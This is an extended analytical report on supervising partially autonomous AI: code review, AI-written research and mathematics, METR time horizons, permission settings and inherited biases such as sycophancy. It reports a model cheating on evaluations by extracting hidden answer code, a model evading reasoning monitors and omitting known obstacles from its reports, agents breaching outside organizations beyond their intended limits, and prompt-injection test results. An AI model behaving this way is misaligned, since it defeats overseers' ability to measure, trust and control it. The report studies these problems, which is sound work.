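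He and colleagues found little sign that more faulty code was getting through review. The revert rate, which is the share of pull requests that undo an earlier change, fell slightly, and developers did not seem to fix bugs more often in the two weeks after an AI-written change. These findings count against the idea that quality collapses when people stop reading most of the code. The AI reviewers may have caught enough of the errors, the code may have improved, or human reviewers may never have caught many bugs in the first place.

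The revert rate is a rough measure, though. It misses undiscovered security flaws and code that works now but will be hard to change later. The total number of reverts also matters, because every faulty change affects users. Reverts per developer rose by an estimated 40%, compared with 80% for all pull requests. The company was also an unusually favorable case, with unlimited spending on AI tools and many new projects. He and colleagues conclude only that quality did not drop suddenly.

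Other evidence suggests that human review is declining. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public AI research projects on the code-sharing website GitHub. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests (proposed code changes) that showed no trace of AI use. The share was typically about eight percentage points lower for those that did. By June 2026, the number of comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of its early 2024 level for AI-written changes and to 46% for the others. Either reviewers were writing less about everyone's code, or AI had written some of the other changes without leaving a trace.

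When people do review AI-written code, it may take them longer. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code needed 11.8% more rounds of review than human-written code. He et al. found no extra rounds at their company, but AI-written changes still took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to approval.

AI reviewers do not seem to have made it easier for developers to keep up with code review. In a survey of developers, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found no support for the idea that using AI for review removes this difficulty. The survey cannot show that AI review fails to help, because the teams with the most code to review may be the ones that adopt it. But if AI reviewers had solved the problem, their users should have reported less difficulty keeping up.

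### Judging AI-written research

Research is harder to check than code because no test can show whether a question was worth asking or an experiment was well chosen. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents had six days, $3,000 for AI usage, and computing power for experiments. The researchers who had written the two papers then reviewed what the agents wrote.

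Both papers were rejected, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but they dropped promising ideas after small, inadequate tests and drew sweeping conclusions from the failures. A later run with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had similar problems.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Kapoor and Narayanan, who co-wrote the study, are also known for arguing that AI will change the world gradually. But the criticisms were specific, and Kirgis and colleagues published the reviews so that others could assess them.

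In this case human judgment was well ahead of the AI system, but the reviewers had spent months on the same questions. Ordinary reviewers have a few hours and often work outside their specialty. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. If AI-written papers were submitted in large numbers, ordinary reviewers would have to check most of them.

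The agents also had AI reviewers, which raised many of the same objections as the human experts. In about fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. This is encouraging, but a reviewer that rejected every paper would have done the same, and Kirgis and colleagues had no good AI-written paper to test it on. The agents also used the criticism poorly. The reviews listed fatal flaws alongside minor ones, and the agents mostly added caveats instead of redesigning the research.

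### Mathematics with and without formal proofs

Mathematics gives the clearest comparison between work that software can check and work that people have to read. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased AI model, with results on 372 groups of problems. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a proof in Lean by late November.

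| | With a Lean proof | Without a Lean proof |
|---|---|---|
| Share of main results | About 42% | About 58% |
| Checked by software | Every step of the argument | Nothing |
| Left for people to check | Whether the formal statement matches the claim, and whether the result is new and important | The same, plus every step of the argument |

For the first group, software has done the most laborious part of the checking. Mathematicians still have to read the formal statement carefully, because a flawless proof of a slightly different theorem would not establish the intended result, but the statement is usually much shorter than the proof. Formal checking can also be quick. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that, according to OpenAI, the model took 88 hours to find a disputed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous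 question about the equations of fluid flow, and 17 more to formalize and verify it.

Errors were found within a day. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on October 7 because a sign error in one invalidated a construction that the other two relied on. It also revised 14 others. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that the company said it found the problem in an internal audit, whereas Infobae credits outside experts. It is unclear whether the withdrawn papers had Lean proofs, so the withdrawals do not show how much more reliable the formally checked results are.

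Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or fixable but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the results that have no Lean proof. An independent panel of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted has not endorsed the findings.

Some of the manuscripts are also very hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who found a paper on one of his favorite problems so unintelligible that he would have thrown it away as a journal editor. She also queried OpenAI's public model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which labeled at least one of the prominent results a serious hallucination. That verdict alone does not show whether the result is wrong or the weaker model failed to recognize a correct proof by a stronger one.

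Software cannot settle whether a result is new, either. An OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems from a list associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists them, replied that the model had only found existing solutions he did not know about, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. A Lean proof would not have revealed this, because the solutions could have been valid, so it took someone who knew the field to notice.

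### Whether the gap is widest under partial autonomy

Judgment does not always fall behind capability. Lean lets people rely on proofs that they could not have found, and the researchers in Kirgis and colleagues' study easily saw what was wrong with the agents' papers. Judgment seems most likely to fall behind on work that has no quick test and that few people have the time or knowledge to assess.

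This problem also arises without autonomy. A chatbot that writes proofs only on request can produce one that its user cannot follow. Partial autonomy makes the problem more serious because the system does much more work, and because an organization may treat human approval as a safeguard even when the person approving the work cannot judge it.

Whether harm peaks in the middle of the transition depends on the kind of failure. Ordinary mistakes could do the most harm then, as with complacency, because a supervisor who already misses most of them cannot get much worse. According to the Elo formula, a supervisor 200 points ahead of a system would miss 24% of its errors, and one 400 points behind would miss 91%. Over that range, the system's error rate would have to fall to about a quarter of its starting level to keep harm per action the same. These numbers are only illustrative, since they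 come from contests against an opponent and ordinary mistakes are probably easier to catch.

A more capable system makes fewer mistakes, but greater ability would not reduce how often a deceptive system tried to sabotage its work. As supervision weakened, more of its attempts would succeed, and the risk would keep rising unless people found a better way to check its work or made it less inclined to deceive them.

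AI-assisted checking helps people evaluate some work they could not evaluate alone. It works best where people and software divide the labor, as when Lean verifies the steps of a proof and a mathematician decides whether the theorem is the right one. Elsewhere, people have to trust an AI reviewer that may share the weaknesses of the system it reviews. Before relying on the reviewer, they can test it on work whose quality they already know. For code, they can plant bugs and count how many it finds. For research, they would need a collection of good and bad papers on questions that experts have already settled. A reviewer that did well on those might still fail to recognize a good answer to a new question.

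## How people decide how much freedom to give a system

Supervisors who cannot judge every piece of work must still decide how much of it to accept unchecked. They rely mainly on the system's test scores, their own experience of it, and how much effort it takes to keep checking. Any of these can make a system seem to deserve more freedom than it does.

### What a time horizon measures

The best-known test result for this purpose is the time horizon, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities. It measures the difficulty of the tasks a system can do by how long they take a person. If a system has a 50% time horizon of two hours, METR predicts it will succeed half the time on tasks that take a human expert two hours. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and found that the horizon of the best systems had doubled about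 every seven months since 2019.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation. For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the work and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve that relates its success rate to the human time. The curve has this form:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

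Here t is the time a person takes to do the task, h is the 50% horizon, and b shows how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half.

A 50% horizon is a poor guide to permissions, because few people would stop checking a system that fails half the time. Suppose a system has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of four hours. The slope of METR's curve, b, is then 1, and extrapolating the curve suggests that the tasks the system completes 99% of the time take a person only about ten minutes. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because it would need many more very short tasks and a few faulty ones could distort the result. METR (2026) has also warned that its curve has too few parameters to fit the top and bottom of the range separately, which makes the ten-minute figure less certain.

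A two-hour horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, but people also misread the name to mean that an agent can safely work alone for two hours. Agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. The test tasks are also cleaner than most real work, since they are self-contained and software can score them.

A user also can't predict from an agent's time horizon how it will do on a particular job. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes when METR looked at its results on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

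### When the tasks became too easy

METR estimates a system's time horizon, which is how long a task takes people when the system succeeds at it half the time. This requires tasks that the system often fails. Such tasks were running out by January 2026, when METR (2026) released an enlarged set of 228 tasks. Only 31 of them would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the rest. The new set also changed the results for old models, raising GPT-5's horizon from 138 minutes to 214.

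When a system succeeds at most of the longest tasks, the curve crosses 50% beyond them, and a few results can move that point a long way. METR has warned since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this task set. *How to game the METR plot* makes a related criticism of the earlier version, which had only 14 tasks in the range that mattered. One or two extra successes raised the horizon significantly, and AI companies were training their models on similar kinds of work.

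In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting a flaw in the test or using a forbidden strategy. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate of the model's ability depended almost entirely on how METR scored the attempts that involved cheating.

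| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

By the first of the three figures, the model was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. The third figure is 24 times the first. METR considered none of the three robust. It relied on the long-term trend and on other test scores, which OpenAI supplied, to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

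For someone setting permissions, the cheating matters more than the correct number of hours. A model that finds a forbidden shortcut is resourceful, which raises the estimate of what it can do. But it has also ignored the limits of its task, which is a reason to give it less freedom, and a single score can't reflect both.

METR found it reassuring that the cheating was so easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would also catch worse behavior. It would worry more if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. A record with no visible misbehavior could therefore be weaker evidence of safety than a record with a little. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra, a model it released in November, suggests that models could learn to avoid detection. As quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the report says the model showed more signs than GPT-6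 Astra of knowing when it was being tested, and was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

METR published a new version of its measurements, with much longer tasks, on November 20, 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) adds that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. But models did badly on tasks that need judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff did not consider any of the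 results useful.

Outside checks support METR's trend more than its individual figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), by LessWrong user ErnestScribbler, reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons rose by 28% to 47% when the analysis included failed human attempts, and a systematic error as large as the differences between people could more than double or halve them.

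Even the doubling time can mislead. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take a person 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Increasing the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Someone deciding what to let an agent do this afternoon needs to know its current horizon, whereas a forecaster can tolerate uncertainty about it if the trend is sound.

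### Test scores and ordinary work

AI companies have begun to publish agents' success rates on work done by company staff. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Progress is fast, but the tasks that agents complete half the time would still take a person a few hours at most, far less than a working week.

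The gap looks larger at higher reliability. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculated that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's benchmark are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

Part of this gap comes from measuring people differently. METR times people who are new to a project. An expert who knows the project well might finish up to ten times faster, so the same task counts as much shorter inside a company. Naam also made his own adjustments to OpenAI's figures and estimated the newest models' benchmark horizons from a general index of AI capability. But other evidence also suggests a gap. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects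 of employees. The six included the two models with the highest scores on Epoch's index.

Average success rates also hide large differences between kinds of work, and the mix of tasks changes because researchers give better agents harder work. iXBT reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring the training of a model, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models for users. It might therefore make sense to give an agent considerable freedom in one part of a project and almost none in another, but users who switch on a mode that allows more freedom usually do so for the whole session.

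### What people learn from experience

Experience with a system may not correct a misleading test score, because people can misjudge how much the system helped them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* reports a trial that METR ran in 2025, in which sixteen developers worked on 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well. A random draw decided whether they could use AI for each task. They expected AI to reduce the time they needed by 24%, and afterward they believed it had reduced it by 20%, but they took 19% longer when they were allowed to use it.

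The developers knew the code and had done the same kind of work without AI for years, but their estimate barely changed with experience, and they were still wrong about whether AI was helping at all. Speed is also fairly easy to judge. People are likely to be worse at estimating how often an agent makes mistakes, because many mistakes go unseen.

The slowdown may be out of date. In February 2026, METR reported a follow-up with newer tools, in which developers from the first trial needed about 18% less time with AI and new recruits about 4% less. Neither estimate rules out no effect, but both probably understate the benefit because some developers withheld tasks they did not want to do without AI. Rosa Del Mar (2026), a summary site, also notes that such trials are becoming harder to repeat as developers grow less willing to take part. The finding about self-assessment does not depend on whether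 AI now saves time, although nobody has shown that users today are as badly mistaken as those 16 developers were.

Weak supervision makes the problem worse. In the first section's invented example, the supervisor caught only four of the 20 errors in 1,000 actions, so the system's error rate would look like 0.4% instead of 2%. A less attentive supervisor would catch even fewer and might conclude that the system had improved. Some missed errors become apparent later, but by then the supervisor may have relaxed the permissions.

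People also rely on agents' reports about their own work. According to passages thezvi quotes, GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely than its predecessor to leave out obstacles it knew about. A user who reads only the summary would then think the task went better than it did.

### More automatic approval, more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows that people give Claude Code more freedom as they gain experience with it. Among users with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran with every action approved automatically. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Users also interrupted Claude Code more often over a similar range, from 5% of turns to about 9%, where a turn is the work between the user's instruction and the point where Claude Code stops.

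One reading is that users become complacent, as the research on automation and the results from Anthropic's 1,053 paid testers would suggest. Anthropic favors a more hopeful reading, in which experienced users supervise differently, letting the agent handle routine steps while they watch the whole task and step in when it goes wrong. If they had simply stopped paying attention, we would expect fewer interruptions, but the rate of interruptions nearly doubled.

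The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence of close monitoring than it looks, though. A user who approves every action can stop the agent by refusing permission, so they rarely need to interrupt. Once they switch to automatic approval, interrupting becomes the main way to stop it. Interruptions could therefore rise even if the user were watching less closely.

The reasons for interrupting are also inconclusive. Anthropic had Claude sort a large sample of interruptions. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical information or corrections. Another 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone. Many interruptions were therefore a normal part of working together. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more guidance.

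Each reading could be true of different people, or of the same person at different times. To tell them apart, researchers would need to know how often users interrupt when something has gone wrong compared with when nothing has. Anthropic's figures combine the two cases. They also compare newer users with more experienced ones, and people who had bad experiences with the agent may have stopped using it before reaching 750 sessions.

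Most agent activity looked fairly safe at the time of the study. In a sample of almost a million actions by software that Anthropic's customers had built on its models, 73% seemed to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8% seemed irreversible. Claude made these judgments and sometimes saw human involvement where there was none, so the true share may be lower than 73%. Human involvement fell as tasks became more complex, from 87% of actions on the simplest tasks to 67% on complex ones.

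### Deployment overhang

Anthropic concluded from this research that there was a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than they exercised in practice. METR had estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks of nearly five hours with a 50% success rate. In Claude Code, the median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and even the longest 0.1% of turns lasted only about 42 minutes.

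Anthropic acknowledges that these figures are not directly comparable, since five hours is how long a person would need and 42 minutes is how long Claude worked. An agent might finish a five-hour task in 42 minutes, in which case there would be no gap.

Changes over time are better evidence. From October 2025 to January 2026, those longest turns nearly doubled in length, from under 25 minutes to over 45. The length rose steadily and did not jump when new models came out, which suggests that people were gradually giving existing models more freedom. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. More freedom accompanied better results there, although Anthropic's engineers know the product unusually well.

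Whether there is an overhang depends on how reliably a model must do a task before it counts as "handling" it. If the standard is 50% reliability, the gap between the model's ability and the freedom it is given may be large, but at 99% it could vanish or reverse. People may also sensibly grant less freedom than a model's ability would allow because a mistake would have serious consequences, and calling the gap an overhang can make this caution sound like waste.

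If the overhang is real, the autonomy people grant to AI systems can grow quickly without any new technology. A company could double the freedom of its agents in a week by changing a default setting, without the testing that a new model would prompt.

### The cost of checking

People also relax permissions because checking takes time. In simple terms, checking an action is worthwhile when

chance of a harmful error × chance of catching it × harm > cost of the check

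Suppose one command in a thousand would do $1,000 worth of damage, and reading a command takes ten seconds of a programmer's time, worth 25 cents. A careful reviewer who catches 90% of the harmful commands prevents an average of 90 cents' worth of damage per command, so the check pays for itself. A reviewer who catches 13.6% of them, like Anthropic's testers, prevents less than 14 cents' worth, so the check costs more than it saves. Poor supervision therefore gives people a reason to remove it, even though careful supervision would be worth the money.

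Anthropic found that by June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point either bypassed its permission checks or told it to stop asking about shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed. Almost half of those who used it from the command line had written standing permissions, and many of these permissions were broad enough to allow almost any command. For such users, automatic review can be safer. The payroll company Gusto adopted Claude Code's auto mode because constant prompts were making its engineers more likely to bypass the checks altogether.

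Other companies are also replacing most approval prompts with automatic review. Cursor, which makes a coding agent, says that its classifier blocks around 4% of the actions it examines, and that users are interrupted in only about 7% of chats in this mode.

Running several agents at once makes individual approval impractical. iXBT reports that by mid-October 2026, more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once, and over 10% were running at least 16. The average amount of agent work per researcher had grown from 4 hours a day to 45.6. A researcher who spent an entire eight-hour day supervising could give each hour of that work about ten and a half minutes.

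Competition gives companies an incentive to loosen permissions. A company that checks everything may release its product later than a rival that does not, and Anthropic says that business users of auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. Those users chose the mode, so it may not have caused the whole difference, but a manager could easily find the number persuasive. None of this shows that any particular company loosened permissions because of a rival.

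Companies can also compete on safety. Anthropic paid an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, to test whether hidden instructions in web pages and other material could trick coding agents into harmful actions. None of the attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with OpenAI's automatic review. OpenAI has since changed its system, and Anthropic had an interest in the result, but a customer who cares about security could still use such a comparison. This competition works only for harms that customers can see and would have to pay for. A company has little reason to count damage to outsiders in the formula above unless the law makes it liable.

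### Work that models lead

AI companies use their own systems more ambitiously than their customers do. In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. People still supervised the work, but the figure does not show how closely, which could range from a weekly meeting to a review of every experiment.

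OpenAI's researchers describe a similar division of labor. According to iXBT, they say that people came up with most of the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, while models helped carry them out. The researchers also think they are still better than the models at choosing promising directions and judging the quality of code, data and writing, though one doubted that this advantage would last long.

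Outsiders have little evidence for judging whether this much delegation is wise. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that its AI development, measured by scores on well-specified tests, was moving roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI. But Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the report before METR published it on November 5, saying it could help competitors, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

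METR also depends on the companies for access. OpenAI had to approve its post on GPT-5.6 Sol before publication. METR says the approval requirement did not change its conclusions, but that the public should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

### When the real limits were wider than the intended ones

When people decide what permissions to give an agent, they assume it can do only what they have allowed. Several incidents in the summer of 2026 showed that this is not always true.

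In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR investigated in August and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

OpenAI had intended the agents to stay within the test, but they could reach one another and an outside company. Nobody who could have stopped them seems to have been watching closely enough. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and OpenAI did not find out until July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible.

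Another breach occurred on July 19, again during evaluations of hacking ability, but this time of OpenAI's own infrastructure. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) links to the company's report. It came three days after Hugging Face's announcement, before OpenAI had traced the first attack to its agents.

At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organizations during misconfigured evaluations, Anadolu Agency reported. The models apparently had access to real systems that the tests were not meant to involve. Some of the breaches happened as early as April, so they may have gone unnoticed for months, although Anthropic could have known about them before disclosing them.

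In each case, the agents had more freedom than the people in charge had decided to give them. The barriers meant to enforce that decision were faulty, so a more cautious permission mode would not have helped. Both companies paused some of their work afterward.

These incidents all happened during tests. To find out what a model can do, evaluators have to let it try, sometimes without its usual restrictions, which is why OpenAI gave METR a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol. Evaluators may therefore have to give a model more freedom before they know how dangerous its abilities are. Doing this in a test environment is safer than doing it in ordinary use only if the environment is actually closed.

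### Whether poor evidence is most dangerous in the middle

Poor evidence matters less for a tool, because a person still decides what to do with each output. It may also matter less for a mature system that has done the same job for years, as Waymo's cars have in a few cities. Under partial autonomy, people repeatedly have to set permissions for new models they have used for only a few weeks, which is a good reason to expect mistakes about permissions to peak at this stage.

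The later fall is less certain, because evidence accumulates more slowly as tasks get longer. If an agent completes n independent tasks without a failure, one can be about 95% confident that its failure rate is below 3/n. Showing that it fails less than 1% of the time therefore takes about 300 tasks without a failure, which is 50 hours of work if each task takes ten minutes and nearly six years if each takes a week. A company could run 300 agents in parallel, but somebody would have to check 300 weeks of work for mistakes, and the company might replace the model before they finished.

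As a system gains autonomy, its reliability becomes more important and harder to demonstrate. If measurement does not improve, people could grant full autonomy on evidence as poor as today's, and being wrong about a system's reliability would have larger consequences. The danger would then keep rising beyond partial autonomy.

People can also take freedom back, which ought to limit the damage from granting too much. One user can return Claude Code to Manual mode with a keystroke, but pulling back is much harder for an organization that has built its work around agents. iXBT reports that when OpenAI asked 101 of its research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their coding agents, the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or 30% of its computing power. A manager with doubts about the agents would have to weigh those doubts against a loss of that size.

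## How human biases enter AI systems and affect what they do

Inherited bias is a human bias that an AI system acquires from what people write, how they rate its answers or how they design its tests. AI systems' mistakes are often not random, because a system with such a bias will lean the same way in every task, including tasks that nobody checks.

The term "human bias" covers three problems in AI systems. A system can acquire an error of reasoning, such as favoring whichever option involves doing nothing. It can acquire a social prejudice, such as approving fewer loans for applicants of one race than for applicants of another with the same finances. It may also acquire something like a human motive, such as a desire for approval or power. Researchers can detect an error of reasoning by asking the same question in two ways, and a prejudice by changing only the applicant's race. Motives are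 much harder to test for, because the same behavior can have several explanations.

### Three ways in

Language models first learn by predicting the next word in a very large body of text, most of it written by people. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026), in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, point out that models tend to reproduce the most common patterns of word use. A common stereotype can therefore shape a model's answers even if it is false. *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models* makes the same point about stereotypes on websites.

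Developers later use human ratings to turn the model into an assistant. The people who rate its answers may reward agreement or caution without noticing, and training then produces more of whichever they reward.

The third route is developers' choice of which tasks a model trains on and which tests it must pass before release. Training strengthens whatever behavior earns a good score, and a bias that the tests do not cover can survive unnoticed.

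### A preference for inaction

Omission bias is the tendency to judge harmful actions more harshly than equally harmful inaction. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared models with a representative sample of 285 Americans. The models were GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1, according to Dolan's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* (2025). The study gave the people and the models 13 moral dilemmas, such as whether to report unethical practices, and 9 problems that set self-interest against the common good.

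The models showed a stronger omission bias than the people did. They were also more altruistic, so they did not exaggerate every human failing. In a second study, with 474 people, most models leaned toward answering "no", which people did not, and rewording a question could reverse the models' advice. A third study, with 491 people and everyday dilemmas from Reddit, found both biases in the models again.

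In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 218 pairs of dilemmas. In one pair, a friend could put down a badly injured deer. In the first version, he waits for instructions, and the question is whether to tell him to go ahead. In the second, he will do it unless somebody objects, and the question is whether to stop him. A model that answers "no" both times leaves the deer alive in one version and dead in the other, so its answers do not reflect a consistent view about what should happen to the deer.

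The table shows how often models of different sizes recommended inaction in both versions. Size is the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts.

| Model family | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 55.0% (12 billion) | 29.8% (27 billion) |
| Llama 3.1 | 49.1% (8 billion) | 11.0% (70 billion) |
| Qwen3.5 | 27.4% (9 billion) | 16.5% (27 billion) |

A model that answered at random would say "no" twice in 25% of cases. The two smallest figures are below that, and Gemini 2.0 Flash had the opposite tendency. It recommended action in both versions 22.7% of the time and inaction in both only 6.3% of the time.

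These percentages depend heavily on the choice of test. Lee and colleagues kept only dilemmas on which an AI model gave conflicting answers when role-playing five schools of moral philosophy. The eight models showed omission bias on about 30% of those dilemmas and on 17% of a random sample from the full pool. "No" also means inaction in every dilemma, so a model that merely favored the word "no" would appear to favor doing nothing.

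Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated these possibilities by varying the direction of the question, the order of the options and their labels. Across 1.35 million trials with ten recent models, the largest apparent biases toward "yes" or "no" came almost entirely from the word itself or its position among the options. Several of the newest models looked unbiased when Huang only reversed the question, but varying the order and labels as well revealed a bias in the verdict itself.

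This weakens the older findings without overturning them. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that changing "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could alter a model's moral judgments, and concluded that earlier claims about such judgments did not hold up. But a bias toward a word still does harm if a company's software sends an agent yes-or-no questions and acts on the replies.

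### Whether text or later training is to blame

Cheung and colleagues' fourth study compared three versions of Llama 3.1. According to Dolan, the chatbot version had strong biases toward inaction and toward answering "no", but the version trained only on text had neither. Centaur, a third version with additional training on data from psychology experiments, also had neither.

The Centaur result is surprising because it suggests that imitating people's choices did not create the problem. The cause may instead be people's ideas about how a chatbot should behave. Raters who reward caution could easily teach a model that doing nothing is the safer answer.

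Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, came to a different conclusion. They took two models already trained on text, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and trained each separately on two sets of instructions with example answers. They repeated each combination three times with different random settings, then measured 32 biases in the resulting models. If the instructions caused the biases, models trained on the same instructions should have had similar biases.

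Models that started from the same text-trained model resembled each other more than models that shared instructions. On a scale from −1 to 1, where higher numbers mean more distinct groups, grouping the results by original model scored 0.104, grouping by instructions scored 0.028, and random grouping scored 0.014. The difference was statistically significant, but even 0.104 indicates loose groups. The same pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had trained.

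The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Itzhak and colleagues measured, among other things, whether a believable conclusion affected how a model judged an argument. Before instruction training, OLMo scored 0.04 and T5 scored −0.03, both close to no bias. Afterward they scored −0.32 and 0.50. When the researchers swapped the models' training instructions, most versions of each model kept the direction of its bias. Later training may therefore bring out a bias whose direction depends on the original text, which would explain why Cheung and colleagues found no bias in the text-only version of Llama.

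Itzhak and colleagues' main experiment also used example answers instead of human ratings, so it provides little evidence about the effects of ratings. Their models were small and are now old.

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, offer indirect evidence on ratings. They gave models questions that psychologists had used to reveal human biases. For example, people who are given $1,000 usually prefer a guaranteed gain of $500 to an even chance of gaining $1,000 or nothing. People who are given $2,000 usually prefer an even chance of losing $1,000 or nothing to a guaranteed loss of $500. Both questions offer the same choice between a guaranteed $1,500 and an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000.

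On six questions about preferences like these, Claude 2 gave one human-like answer and the more advanced Claude 3 Opus gave four. On ten questions about beliefs, which have correct answers, Gemini 1.0 Pro got two right and Gemini 1.5 Pro got all ten. Bini and colleagues suspect that human ratings made the models' preferences more human-like, while more data and computing power made their beliefs more accurate. They did not test either explanation. The models date from 2023 and 2024.

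### Sycophancy

Human ratings are more clearly linked to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of the truth. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) traces early reports of it to Perez and colleagues, who noticed in 2022 that models repeated users' preferred answers back to them. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues found that both people and models trained to predict human ratings sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with the user to a correct one. Training on such ratings therefore encourages agreement, and Wen and colleagues found that it can also make wrong answers more convincing.

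A sycophantic chatbot that goes along with a user's mistake gives bad advice. A sycophantic agent can also act on the mistake. If a programmer wrongly blames a database for a fault, the agent may rewrite the database code instead of pointing out that the fault lies elsewhere.

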